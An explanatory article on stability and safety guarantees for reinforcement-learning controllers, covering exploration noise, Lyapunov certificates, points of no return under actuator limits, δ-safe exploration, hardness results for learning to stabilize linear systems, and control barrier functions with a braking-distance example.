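# Stability guarantees for reinforcement learning in cars, medicine and other safety-critical systems

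## What exploration, stability and a region of attraction are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trying actions and observing the results. Some of its best-known successes are in games such as Go and backgammon, where a bad move can only lose the game, but researchers also apply it to robots, energy storage and self-driving cars. Control theory, an older engineering discipline, designs the feedback systems that steer aircraft and run chemical plants. One of its central aims is stability, which means that the controlled system returns to its target after a disturbance. Some researchers in both fields argue that a controller that learns by trial and error needs a mathematical proof of stability before anyone uses it on a car or a patient, because some trials cause irreversible harm.

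### The learning loop and three ways to explore

The system's state at any moment is a list of numbers that describes whatever affects what happens next. For a car, these include its position, heading and speed, and those of nearby vehicles. The program picks an action, such as a steering angle. The system then moves to a new state, and the program receives a reward, a number by which the designer scores the result. This loop then repeats. The rule that picks an action from the current state is called the policy, and is now often a neural network. Control engineers usually minimise costs, while reinforcement learning maximises rewards, but a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) treats the two fields as working on the same problem in different notations.

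An action that pays well now can lead to a state that pays badly for a long time, so the immediate reward is a poor guide. The value function corrects for this. The value of a state is the total reward that the program can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = expected value of r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the action value Q(x, u) as the value of taking action u in state x and following the policy from then on. If a program had the exact values of the best achievable Q, it could always take the action with the highest value. In practice it has only estimates based on the actions it has tried, and its estimate for an untried action may be badly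 wrong. Exploration means taking actions other than the one with the highest estimate to correct those estimates.

The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Even a small ε produces many random actions when decisions are frequent. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) simulate a pendulum in steps of a hundredth of a second. At that rate, a program with ε = 0.1 would take about ten random actions every second.

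When actions are continuous quantities, such as a motor's torque, programmers often add Gaussian noise instead. The policy computes a torque, and the program adds a random number drawn from a bell curve. If the policy computes a torque of 0.5 newton-metres and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, about two thirds of the commands fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and roughly one in twenty falls below 0.1 or above 0.9. Larger departures are rarer still, but Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so only a separate limit on the command rules out a very large one.

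The remaining method makes the policy itself random. The policy gives a probability for each action, and the program draws from those probabilities. In the softmax or Boltzmann version, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents alongside epsilon-greedy, each action gets a weight proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and a higher "temperature" τ makes the choice more random. If two actions have estimated values of 1 and 0, the program picks the worse one 27% of the time at τ = 1 and about once in 22,000 choices at τ = 0.1.

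*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) classes these methods as "myopic" exploration. They explore inefficiently in some tasks but work well in many others, and practitioners often choose them because they are simple. None of them takes danger into account. Boltzmann exploration does avoid actions with low estimates, but an estimate is usually low because the program has already tried that action or a similar one and got a bad result.

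*Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Continuous Control of Robotic Arms* (2018) explains that *off-policy* algorithms can train a policy with no randomness while a different, random policy collects the data. The controller that a company installs after training may therefore never explore.

### A pendulum with a weak motor

Control theory starts from a dynamical system, which in discrete time is a rule for getting from one state to the next:

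x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x is the state, u is the action and f is the dynamics, meaning the physics of the machine. (Reinforcement learning more often uses a probability distribution over next states, which allows for chance.) If a policy π picks the action, then u(t) = π(x(t)) and the rule becomes x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), so the current state determines the next one. The system and the policy, each reacting to the other, form the closed loop. Changing the policy changes the closed loop, even when the machine stays the same.

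The standard teaching example is a rigid pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. Gross, Maywald and colleagues, in *Analytic Estimation of Region of Attraction of an LQR Controller*, built one with a 0.676-kilogram mass 0.45 metres from the axle. Its state is its angle from upright and its speed of rotation. Gravity exerts its greatest torque, 2.98 newton-metres, when the arm is horizontal, and they limited the motor to half of that. Gravity's torque grows with the sine of the angle, so the motor can hold the arm still only up to 30 degrees from upright. At 45 degrees gravity exerts about 2.1 newton-metres against the motor's 1.49, so an arm released there at rest falls whatever the policy does.

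An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop maps to itself. For example, the arm is at an equilibrium when it is upright and motionless, because it stays there if nothing disturbs it. This is a weak property, because even a ball balanced on a hilltop has it. *Stabilization Learning* (Quan, 2026) contrasts that ball with one at the bottom of a bowl, which rolls back after a push. An equilibrium is stable if the system stays as close to it as we like, provided that it starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it over time. A hanging pendulum without friction is stable but not asymptotically stable, because after a nudge it keeps swinging in a small arc forever. With friction, it eventually comes to rest, so it is asymptotically stable.

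Convergence alone is not enough for safety. *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake's (2024) MIT course notes, describes a controller that pumps energy into a pendulum until it reaches the top, from almost any starting state. But a small push at the top can send the arm all the way round the circle before it returns. If people are near the machine, that swing could cause an accident. Asymptotic stability rules it out by requiring the system to stay close to its target state after a small push, as well as converge to it. In the argument about learned controllers, "stability" means this stronger property.

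Both properties usually hold only near the equilibrium. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the closed loop stays within bounds and converges to the target. For the pendulum, this region depends on the arm's speed as well as its angle. In one run by Gross and colleagues, the balancing policy took over when the arm was about 75 degrees from upright and rising at 4.4 radians (some 250 degrees) per second, and the policy balanced it. The same policy cannot recover an arm that is only 20 degrees from upright but already falling at two radians per second, because the motor cannot stop it before 30 degrees, beyond which gravity is stronger than the motor.

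The region of attraction is also an invariant set, which means that the closed-loop system never leaves it once inside. However, not every invariant set is a region of attraction, because a system can stay inside a set without converging. For example, a car could drift from side to side forever without leaving its lane.

A region of attraction belongs to one policy. That policy fails from a state outside the region, but the state may still be recoverable, meaning that *some* available sequence of actions leads from it back to the safe region. The safe region is the set of states in which the system must stay or to which it must be able to return. Richards and colleagues describe their simulated pendulum as unable to recover once it is outside the region of attraction, which is true under their balancing policy. Tedrake shows that another policy may still bring a fallen pendulum back by swinging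 it to and fro until it has enough energy, unless friction is too strong and the motor too weak.

### Proving a return without computing the path

The motion of even a simple pendulum has no convenient formula, but we can prove stability from its energy, without calculating where the arm is at each moment. A hanging pendulum with friction loses energy whenever it moves and never gains any, so it must end up at rest. If it started with a small swing, it comes to rest at the bottom.

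Mechanical energy does not help with the upright pendulum, because the motor can add energy as well as remove it. We can instead use a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is a function of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step of the closed loop. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese check this in discrete time by comparing the function's value at the next state with its value at the current one. The function is like a bowl over the space of states, with the system always moving downhill.

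Tedrake's smallest example has a single state variable x that changes at the rate −x + x³. At x = 0.9 the rate is −0.17, so x moves towards zero. At x = 1.1 the rate is +0.23, so x grows without bound. From any nonzero starting point between −1 and 1, the function ½x² decreases over time, which proves that the interval lies in the region of attraction without solving for x as a function of time. The exact theorem puts conditions on the dynamics and on the region where the function decreases. A function or set that has been checked and proves stability or invariance in this way is called a certificate. Finding a suitable function is the difficult part, and Vernade and colleagues say it takes hard work, skill and experience. They note that much of the literature on adaptive control deals with constructing such functions as well as designing controllers.

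### Two meanings of "stable"

Machine-learning researchers also call *training* stable when successive updates to the policy settle down instead of diverging or swinging about, which shows up as a smooth curve of rising reward. This is a property of the learning process, while control engineers use stability to mean a property of the car or pendulum when a particular policy controls it. *KCRL* (2022) points out that the usual formulation of reinforcement learning does not require the closed loop to be stable, and that finishing the training does not formally guarantee its stability.

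A learning algorithm could converge smoothly to the best policy and still produce an unstable system. For example, let x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), so that without control any deviation doubles at each step, and let the cost of each step be x² + u². With a discount factor of 0.2, the policy with the lowest total discounted cost is u = −0.62x. Under this policy x(t+1) = 1.38x(t), and a deviation of 1 grows past 25 within ten steps. The policy u = −1.5x would halve the deviation at each step, but its total discounted cost is higher, because the discount gives little weight to later growth while the control effort counts immediately.

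A discount of 0.2 is far steeper than designers normally use. Vernade and colleagues show that the conflict disappears for linear systems with quadratic costs and no discount, because the optimal total cost is then itself a Lyapunov function. In other cases, a good training curve is not evidence that the system returns to its target. A policy does not have to be dangerous while it is being trained, however. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on a simulated pendulum, which never fell over while the policy was changing.

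### The argument for a proof

If that simulated pendulum had fallen over, it would have done no harm, because a programmer can reset a simulation. Much of reinforcement learning depends on such resets. A setting is safety-critical when a failure causes severe harm that nobody can undo. Richards and colleagues give self-driving cars and robots for palliative care as examples, because of their contact with human life. The definition excludes a thermostat that overshoots by a degree, because the harm is reversible, and a warehouse robot that crushes a cardboard box, because the harm is minor, though permanent.

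Berkenkamp and colleagues use a self-driving car to argue for stability proofs. Ideally the car's software would keep improving, but random exploratory actions "almost certainly lead to a crash". The learning algorithm therefore has to consider whether the car can recover from an action, for instance by returning to a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane. They equate this ability to recover with asymptotic stability. Richards and colleagues add that someone must verify a certificate for a state before the system explores it. In general terms, the argument has four premises.

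1. Learning needs exploration. A program that always took the action it currently rates highest would collect no data about the others, and could not discover that one of them is better.

2. Some explored actions lead to states with no way back. The claim concerns states that are unrecoverable under every available policy, which is more than being outside the region of attraction of the present one.

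3. Nobody can list all of these states, or find them all by testing, beforehand. Gross and colleagues did map the region of attraction of their pendulum by brute force, with 100,000 simulations that took about five hours for each set of parameters. But a pendulum's state has two numbers. A grid with 100 values for each has 10,000 points, and the same grid for a drone with twelve state variables has 10²⁴.

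4. So the engineer must prove recovery first. Before the program tries an action on the real system, somebody has to produce a set of states that the action cannot take the system out of, and a policy that brings the system back from every state in that set.

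## Judging whether exploration can reach a state with no way back

The argument's first two premises are that learning needs exploration and that some exploratory actions lead to states with no way back. Whether they hold depends on the system, and a short calculation shows how much can turn on them. Take a policy that learns on the real system and makes ten decisions a second. Suppose that 5% of its actions are random, and that 1% of those random actions put the system into an unrecoverable state. At each decision the chance of disaster is then 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. A minute contains 600 decisions, so the chance of disaster within a minute is

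1 − (1 − 0.0005)^600 ≈ 26%

An hour contains 36,000 decisions, and the chance of getting through all of them unharmed is about one in 66 million.

The 1% is only an example, and the risk depends heavily on it. If one random action in a million were irrecoverable, the risk would be 0.18% in an hour, which an experimenter might accept for a single machine in a laboratory, but 83% over 1,000 hours.

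### Jitter and sustained exploration

The calculation assumes that the hazard is constant and that each random action is harmful or harmless independently of the others, but usually neither assumption is true. A car on an empty airfield can survive almost any steering command that lasts a tenth of a second, while the same command beside a lorry on a motorway may be fatal. An average hazard of 1% can therefore come from a very high hazard in a few states and none in the rest. A reasonably good policy also avoids those few states through the 95% of its actions that are not random.

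Independent random pushes partly cancel, so their typical net effect grows only with the square root of their number. A hundred of them add up to about ten times the size of one, compared with a hundred times if they all act in the same direction. A heavy machine may therefore hardly respond to independent jitter, in which case the calculation overstates the danger.

For the same reason, jitter is a poor way to learn. *Fade to... Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026) describes the resulting exploration as jerky and "locally constrained". Researchers have therefore turned to noise that stays similar from one step to the next. White noise is independent at each step, red noise drifts slowly, and pink noise lies in between. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises experiments in which pink noise did best for off-policy algorithms. For PPO, a popular algorithm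 that learns only from actions taken by its current policy, *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) recommends a default between white and pink.

López and Cruz compared 49 schedules for changing the colour of the exploration noise during training, on four tasks with a robot arm and a robot hand. Gradually shifting the noise towards red halved the jerk of the movements in every task, and they recommend this as the default for off-policy robot learning. Smoother motion probably reduces wear on gears and motors. But redder noise pushes in the same direction for longer, which carries the machine further, so an engineer who follows this advice can no longer count on the noise to average out.

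### A point of no return in one variable

A system with a single state variable is enough to show how an action becomes irreversible:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with |u(t)| at most 1

The target is x = 0. Without control, any deviation grows by 20% at each step, and the actuator can add or subtract at most 1. From a positive x, the lowest value any controller can reach in one step is 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 5. At 5, full power only holds the system in place, and above 5, the excess over 5 grows by 20% a step even at full power. The same holds for negative x at −5, so no controller can bring the system back to 0 once |x| reaches 5.

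At x = 4.5, the system can still recover. Full correction takes it to 4.4 in one step, and a controller that keeps correcting can reach zero in 13 steps. But a single exploratory action of u = +1 takes it to 6.4. After that, the lowest values any controller can achieve are 6.68, then 7.02, and they keep rising. Even doing nothing for one step at x = 4.5 would make recovery impossible, because x would rise to 5.4.

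The risk that an exploratory action makes a return impossible depends on the state. If the action is a random number spread evenly between −1 and 1, the share of actions that make a return impossible is zero at x = 3, 10% at 3.5, 40% at 4 and 70% at 4.5. No single action can make a return impossible while |x| is below 3.33.

A series of actions can reach a state with no way back, though. Four actions of +1 in a row take the system from the target to 1, 2.2, 3.64 and then 5.37. Suppose the policy corrects as hard as necessary whenever it is not exploring, 5% of its actions are exploratory, and each of these is +1 or −1 with equal probability. At ten decisions a second, four exploratory actions in a row with the same sign occur about once every 36 hours. If the program holds each exploratory action for four steps, the first one is enough to take the system from the target to 5.37.

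The boundary at 5 is the actuator's limit divided by the growth rate, 1/0.2. If the true growth rate were 30%, the boundary would be at 3.33, and an engineer who assumed 20% would wrongly think the system could recover from x = 4. Because the boundary depends on the growth rate, its exact position is hardest to know for the systems that most need learning.

Hu and Lin (2001), in *Null Controllability*, define the null controllable region as all states that limited actuators can steer to the target. In the example, this region is the interval between −5 and 5. Stein (1989) warned in a lecture, *Respect the Unstable*, that an unstable system with limited actuators is never stable from every starting state. In the printed version, Stein (2003) explains that far enough out along an unstable direction, the growth exceeds the most the actuator can subtract. A limit on how fast the actuator can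 move has the same effect.

Stein illustrates this with the Saab Gripen, a fighter aircraft that is unstable by design and crashed on landing in 1989, during one of its first test flights. The official investigation was still open when Stein wrote, but press reports blamed control laws that became unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. That controller did not learn or explore. An ordinary command or a gust of wind can push an unstable machine across its boundary, and exploration adds another possible cause.

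### How much exploration does learning need?

Much of the theory of exploration models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. It then assumes that the process is *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out that most physical systems are not ergodic, because they would break before a program had explored much. A robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own after a crash. Standard algorithms nevertheless favour states that they have rarely visited, and their guarantees of efficient learning depend on ergodicity.

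*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a tiny example to show why some assumption is unavoidable. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the program has no information about which is which. It can't safely rule out either action, because that action might be the good one, or try either, because a wrong choice is permanent.

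*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem about programs whose performance approaches the best achievable in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such a program has to keep trying everything. If the environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever, every event eventually either happens or becomes permanently unreachable. In such an environment, the program therefore ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. The definition of optimality doesn't penalize entering a trap, because it compares a trapped program with the best policy available from inside the trap.

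The theorem applies to programs that must succeed in every computable world, given infinite time. The controller of an insulin pump or a car only has to work in one fairly well-known kind of world. The theorem is therefore an argument against unlimited exploration, but it doesn't show that useful learning requires dangerous trials. A clinical trial, for example, assigns treatments at random, but only among those that doctors already consider acceptable.

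Learning requires information about untried actions, and a person can supply some of it. Plaut and colleagues let the program ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar states, much as a human driver might supervise an automated car. They prove that both the program's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help go to zero over time. The proof assumes that what is right in one state is usually right in similar ones, and the guaranteed convergence is slow when the state has many variables. The bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the dimension of the state space. With n = 12, halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes about 67 million (2²⁶) times as many steps.

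*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) lets a cautious program abstain instead of relying on a mentor, with a guarantee that holds when the distribution of situations stays fixed. The first premise is weaker than it sounded, because an engineer can replace some exploration on the real system with a mentor, a simulator or prior knowledge, but then depends on their quality.

### Exploring only where a return is likely

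Moldovan and Abbeel rely on prior knowledge. Their program starts with a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible model of the world, and it updates this belief as it observes more. They call a policy δ-safe if somebody could interrupt it at a random time and then bring the system home with probability at least δ. In symbols, there must be a return policy for which

average over the belief of P(system reaches home from where the interruption finds it) ≥ δ

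Setting δ = 0.98 means that, according to the belief, the helicopter can land safely at least 98% of the time when the experimenter calls it back. The program then searches for the δ-safe policy that explores most.

Two of their small examples show how easily a looser definition of safety goes wrong. In one, a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state, so labelling individual states or actions as safe is not enough to tell the policies apart. In the other, two equally likely models each contain a way home, but the routes differ and the program can't tell which one to take, so knowing that a route exists doesn't help it.

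In the remaining example, Moldovan and Abbeel construct two equally likely models under which a policy is unsafe, although it is safe under their average. For example, suppose a rover can drive into a pit whose wall is equally likely to be always climbable or never climbable. In the average model, each attempt to climb out succeeds half the time, so a rover that keeps trying will eventually get out, and its chance of return is 100%. In reality, half of all such rovers stay in the pit forever. An engineer who fits a single best model and proves recovery in it can make the same mistake.

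Finding δ-safe policies is also computationally hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this using 3SAT, a puzzle made of clauses that each join three statements with "or", such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies every clause. No known method solves all such puzzles quickly.

The proof turns the puzzle into a map. The way home from an outpost has one stage for each clause, and each stage has three gates, one for each statement in the clause. A gate opens only if its statement is true, and the belief gives every combination of true and false the same probability. A robot that goes to the outpost and waits there has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution, because a solution is a combination that opens at least one gate at every stage. So any method that could always decide quickly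 whether a δ-safe policy exists could also solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly. This is what *NP-hard* means. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many practical problems are easier.

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid this problem by using a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They plan with the average model but subtract a penalty for every transition whose outcome is uncertain. In the pit example, the penalty is 0.5 for each attempt, and the guaranteed chance of return is 0 when the true chance is 50%, so the condition errs on the safe side. In their experiments, they found that the penalty was about twice as large as necessary. Halving it also gives exactly 50% in the pit example.

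The method was tested on a simulated Mars rover. The terrain came from satellite measurements of a 2-kilometre by 1-kilometre area, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so many descents were one-way. Each run lasted 15,000 steps, and success was measured by how much the entropy, or uncertainty, of the rover's height map fell.

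| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the other three learned more than twice as much as it did. A rover with δ = 0.98 that judged safety by the average model did as badly as the unconstrained one. A safety constraint can therefore make exploration more productive as well as safer when some mistakes are permanent.

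The experiment is less encouraging for cars. It covers one simulated area, and the rover started with a map accurate to about a quarter of a metre. The rover could not explore with δ = 1. The algorithm replans after every step and treats the current square as its new home, so the 98% applies to each plan, not to the whole journey. A 2% chance of losing the machine may be tolerable for a rover, but not for a car with passengers.

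### The cost of starting without a controller

Chen and Hazan (2021), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, study a program that starts with almost no knowledge of the system it controls. The system is linear, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) plus possible disturbances, where x and u are now lists of numbers and A and B are unknown matrices. The program gets one continuous run, without resets, a simulator or a controller that already stabilizes the system. Chen and Hazan measure its *regret*, which is its total cost minus that of the best controller in a reference class.

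For every learning algorithm, there is provably a linear system on which the regret is at least exponential in the system's size. "Size" here is a sum that includes the number of state variables, the number of controls and bounds on the system's parameters. The result holds even without noise and with a separate actuator for every state variable.

Suppose a system's deviation x follows x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t), where u is the program's action and the unknown constant a is either 2 or −2. If x starts at 1, the action that brings it to zero is −2 when a is 2 and +2 when a is −2. Any first action therefore at least doubles the size of the deviation in one of the two cases. After that step, the program can calculate a and bring x to zero with its next action.

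Chen and Hazan construct a system with many variables in which each step turns the state towards a direction where the program has not yet seen the system respond. The program then faces the same gamble again, with a deviation twice as large. Chen and Hazan can choose each new part of the system after the program has chosen its action, because the earlier observations are compatible with any choice. If the program makes no random choices, the deviation in a system with d variables reaches at least 2^(d−1) times its initial size, which is 2,048 times for d = 12.

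Randomizing the actions does not help, which Chen and Hazan show by filling A with random numbers. Each step reveals the effect of A on at most two new directions, those of the current state and the chosen action. After d/8 steps the program has seen at most a quarter of the directions, and the squared length of the part of the state outside them has very probably at least doubled at every step. A controller that knew A could have brought the state to zero in a single step, so the growth comes entirely from not knowing A.

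This bound on cost does not by itself prove that any state is unrecoverable. The theorem sets no limit on the size of actions, and Chen and Hazan's own algorithm learns the system by applying enormous test inputs, then calculates a controller that brings the state back down. They leave open whether much smaller inputs would work. Real actuators have limits, however, so an unstable real system has a boundary like the one at 5. A deviation that grows 2,000-fold during learning will probably cross it. The two results together support the second premise much better than either does alone.

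*Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) studies how much *data* is needed to find a stabilizing controller. Its first example has two variables. The action moves the second variable, which then moves the first through a coupling α. The right correction depends on the sign of α, and if α is small, it takes a lot of noisy data to determine that sign. In longer chains of this kind, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Under further assumptions, it is at most exponential in the *controllability index*, the number of steps the actions need to influence every variable. Systems with many actuators have a small index and are easier to learn.

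In those examples the noise did not reach every variable, and Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether the problem would be easy if it did. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* that it can remain hard. They found pairs of systems that behave almost identically, but no single linear controller can stabilize both, so the program has to find out which one it is controlling. If the unstable variable triples at each step and the couplings have strength 0.5, the minimum amount of data quadruples with every additional variable. In their simulations the required data grew exponentially even though only one number in the system was unknown.

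These are worst cases, and they don't apply to several kinds of system. A system that returns to its target by itself is stable without any learning. If only a few of a system's independent patterns of motion, or modes, are unstable, the program can concentrate on learning those. Hu, Wierman and Qu, in *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, let the system run freely so that the unstable modes dominate, then learn only those modes. With k unstable modes among n variables, their method needs on the order of k log n samples. The deviation still grows during learning, but much less than if the program had to learn the whole system.

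Resets also help, because they return the state to a small value before it grows too large. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) and *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) both measure data by the number of separate runs of the system. In *On Stochastic Continuous-Time Linear System Identification for Adaptive Stabilization* (2026), a few long runs did about as well as many short ones. An engineer can reset a test rig that has a safety catch, but not a car that has crashed.

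The simplest way to avoid this problem is to start with a controller that already works. Most research on learned control assumes one, as Hu and colleagues note with some dissatisfaction, and so does the 2017 algorithm by Berkenkamp and colleagues. Few people would put an untrained network in charge of an aircraft, so Chen and Hazan's theorem applies to a situation that most projects can avoid. The theorem is a strong reason to have a stabilizing controller before learning starts, but it is less useful for judging how much an existing controller may safely explore.

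How fast deviations grow also matters. Stein describes the X-29, an experimental aircraft so unstable that deviations could grow as e^(6t), with t in seconds. Its computers took 80 samples a second, so without control a deviation would grow about 2.5-fold over 12 samples and about 1,800-fold over 100.

### A checklist for a given system

The following steps help to decide whether exploration can take a particular system past a point of no return.

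1. List the outcomes that nobody can reverse, and work back from each to the last moment at which some action could still prevent it. A car that approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared passes that point 25 metres before the wall.

2. Find out what happens when the controls stay neutral. If small deviations grow and the actuators have limits, a point of no return exists. Calculate where it is with the fastest growth and the weakest actuator that the data allow. If no deviation grows exponentially in a linear model, and the actuators can influence every mode that does not die out by itself, even limited actuators can bring the model back from any state. The real system may still have walls and craters that the model leaves out.

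3. Look for one-way steps that have nothing to do with instability, such as a slope too steep to climb again, an empty battery or permanent damage to tissue.

4. Include the speed limits of the actuators and the delays in sensors and computers. They move the point of no return closer to the target.

5. Start from the worst state in which exploration is allowed, and add the longest series of exploratory actions in one direction to the largest likely disturbance. Checking single actions is not enough, as the four steps from 0 to 5.37 show. If the noise has no maximum size, put a limit on the command first.

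6. Repeat the check for every model that is still plausible, using the same return policy each time. Don't average the models.

7. Time the rescue. A human supervisor, a reset or a backup controller counts only if it can act before the point of no return. A person who needs a second to react can't save a machine whose deviations double every tenth of a second.

8. Check whether the policy will explore at all after installation. If it won't, the danger comes from disturbances and from errors in the policy, and the first premise no longer applies.

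If exploration stays short of the point of no return in every plausible model, the second premise is false for that system, and its designers can treat mistakes as a normal part of learning. If exploration reaches that point in any plausible model, or if nobody can work out where the point is, the designers need to restrict exploration to states from which they can show that the system will return.

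## Choosing the safe region and the strength of the guarantee

Proving that a system will return to a safe region requires defining the region and deciding how certain the return must be. "The car must not crash" is too vague for a proof because it doesn't specify whether one crash in a million hours is acceptable, or whether a car still counts as safe two seconds before a crash it can no longer avoid.

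### Four possible targets

The usual target in safe reinforcement learning is a limit on expected cost. The designer gives each step a cost c, which measures harm as the reward r measures success. A Markov decision process with such a cost and a limit D is a *constrained* Markov decision process. The program looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those for which

expected value of c(0) + γ c(1) + γ² c(2) + … ≤ D

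*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives one reason why limiting the total cost is popular. The total cost has the same mathematical form as the total reward, so a program can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and train on the difference with ordinary methods.

A designer can instead list forbidden states and require that the system never enters them. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), Oh, Lidard and colleagues built a driving assistant for a racing simulator, and the forbidden states are those where the car is off the track or touching another car. Such a list is easy to write. But *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that checking at each step whether the system is in a forbidden state is not enough, because failure is already unavoidable from some permitted states.

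An invariant set that contains no forbidden states also excludes the states from which reaching a forbidden one is unavoidable. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) define safety as the invariance of a chosen set. The largest set without forbidden states that some policy can make invariant is called the viability kernel or the maximal safe set.

The remaining target is convergence, the asymptotic stability described in the first section. In software verification, "safety" means that bad things never happen and "liveness" means that good things eventually do. Ames and colleagues apply this distinction to control, where staying in an invariant set is a safety property and convergence is a liveness property.

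The one-variable system from the previous section, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with |u| at most 1, shows how the targets differ. Suppose the machine breaks when |x| exceeds 8. The state x = 6 is not forbidden, but from there the machine breaks seven steps later even at full correction. The largest set a controller can make invariant runs from −5 to 5, including the end points, but convergence to zero requires |x| below 5. A limit on expected cost could allow even x = 6 if few runs reached it.

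### Stability without safety, and safety without stability

If a robot on a flat, empty floor always drives straight towards its charging dock, at a speed proportional to its distance from the dock, the squared distance to the dock always decreases. The squared distance is therefore a Lyapunov function, and the region of attraction is the whole floor. If a pillar with a half-metre radius is then placed two metres east of the dock, a robot that starts four metres east of the dock will drive into it. The stability proof was correct for the empty floor, but it put no condition on the robot's route.

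If the engineer adds a rule that cancels any movement into the pillar, the same robot is safe but never reaches the dock. It stops at the pillar's edge, 2.5 metres from the dock, and stays there until its battery is flat.

A better policy would steer round the pillar, but if the robot's velocity changes continuously with its position, no policy can avoid the pillar and also reach the dock from *every* starting point. From some starting points the robot passes the pillar on the left, from others on the right, and between them there is at least one from which it does neither. Certificates have a related limitation. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (2020) notes that an earlier method, which proves safety and stability with a single function over the whole space, requires the unsafe set to be unbounded, which rules out a pillar. The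 remedy is to define the function only on the starting states from which the system can both avoid the obstacle and converge.

The engineer could also use a disc around the dock with a radius of 1.4 metres, which does not reach the pillar. A robot that starts inside this disc never leaves it and always reaches the dock. Ames and colleagues consider this too restrictive in general, because a Lyapunov function makes every smaller disc invariant too, so the robot could never move away from the dock, even briefly to get around an obstacle. Using one function to prove invariance and another to prove convergence avoids this restriction.

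An engineer can't make just any region invariant. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (de Sa, 2026) derives conditions that a region must meet for a control barrier function to exist for it.

### The braking set

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a stationary obstacle and can only brake, it can no longer avoid a collision. Full braking reduces the impact speed to √(400 − 360) = 6.3 metres per second, or about 23 km/h. Derajić (2026) similarly notes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that whether a robot can avoid a collision depends on its speed, its orientation and the obstacle's movement as well as on the distance.

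To find the boundary, let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the strongest braking. The margin

h = d − v²/(2b)

is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. If the car brakes at a rate a, then d falls at the rate v, while the stopping distance v²/(2b) shrinks at the rate va/b. The margin therefore changes at the rate

−v + va/b = −v(1 − a/b)

Under full braking, a = b and the margin stays constant. With any weaker braking it falls, and nothing makes it rise. A car with h ≥ 0 can always stop in time, and a car with h < 0 can't. The set

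d ≥ v²/(2b)

is therefore the largest region in which braking can prevent a collision. It is invariant under any policy that brakes fully whenever h reaches zero. As long as h is positive, the policy may do what it likes, including explore. This is a case of Nagumo's theorem from the 1940s, which Ames and colleagues take as the starting point of the field. Under mild smoothness conditions, the set h ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when h is not falling anywhere on its boundary.

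Now suppose the brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the computer orders braking. The car covers another 10 metres in that time, so the order must come at least 43.3 metres from the obstacle. If the car might be accelerating at 2 metres per second squared during the delay, the required distance rises to 47 metres.

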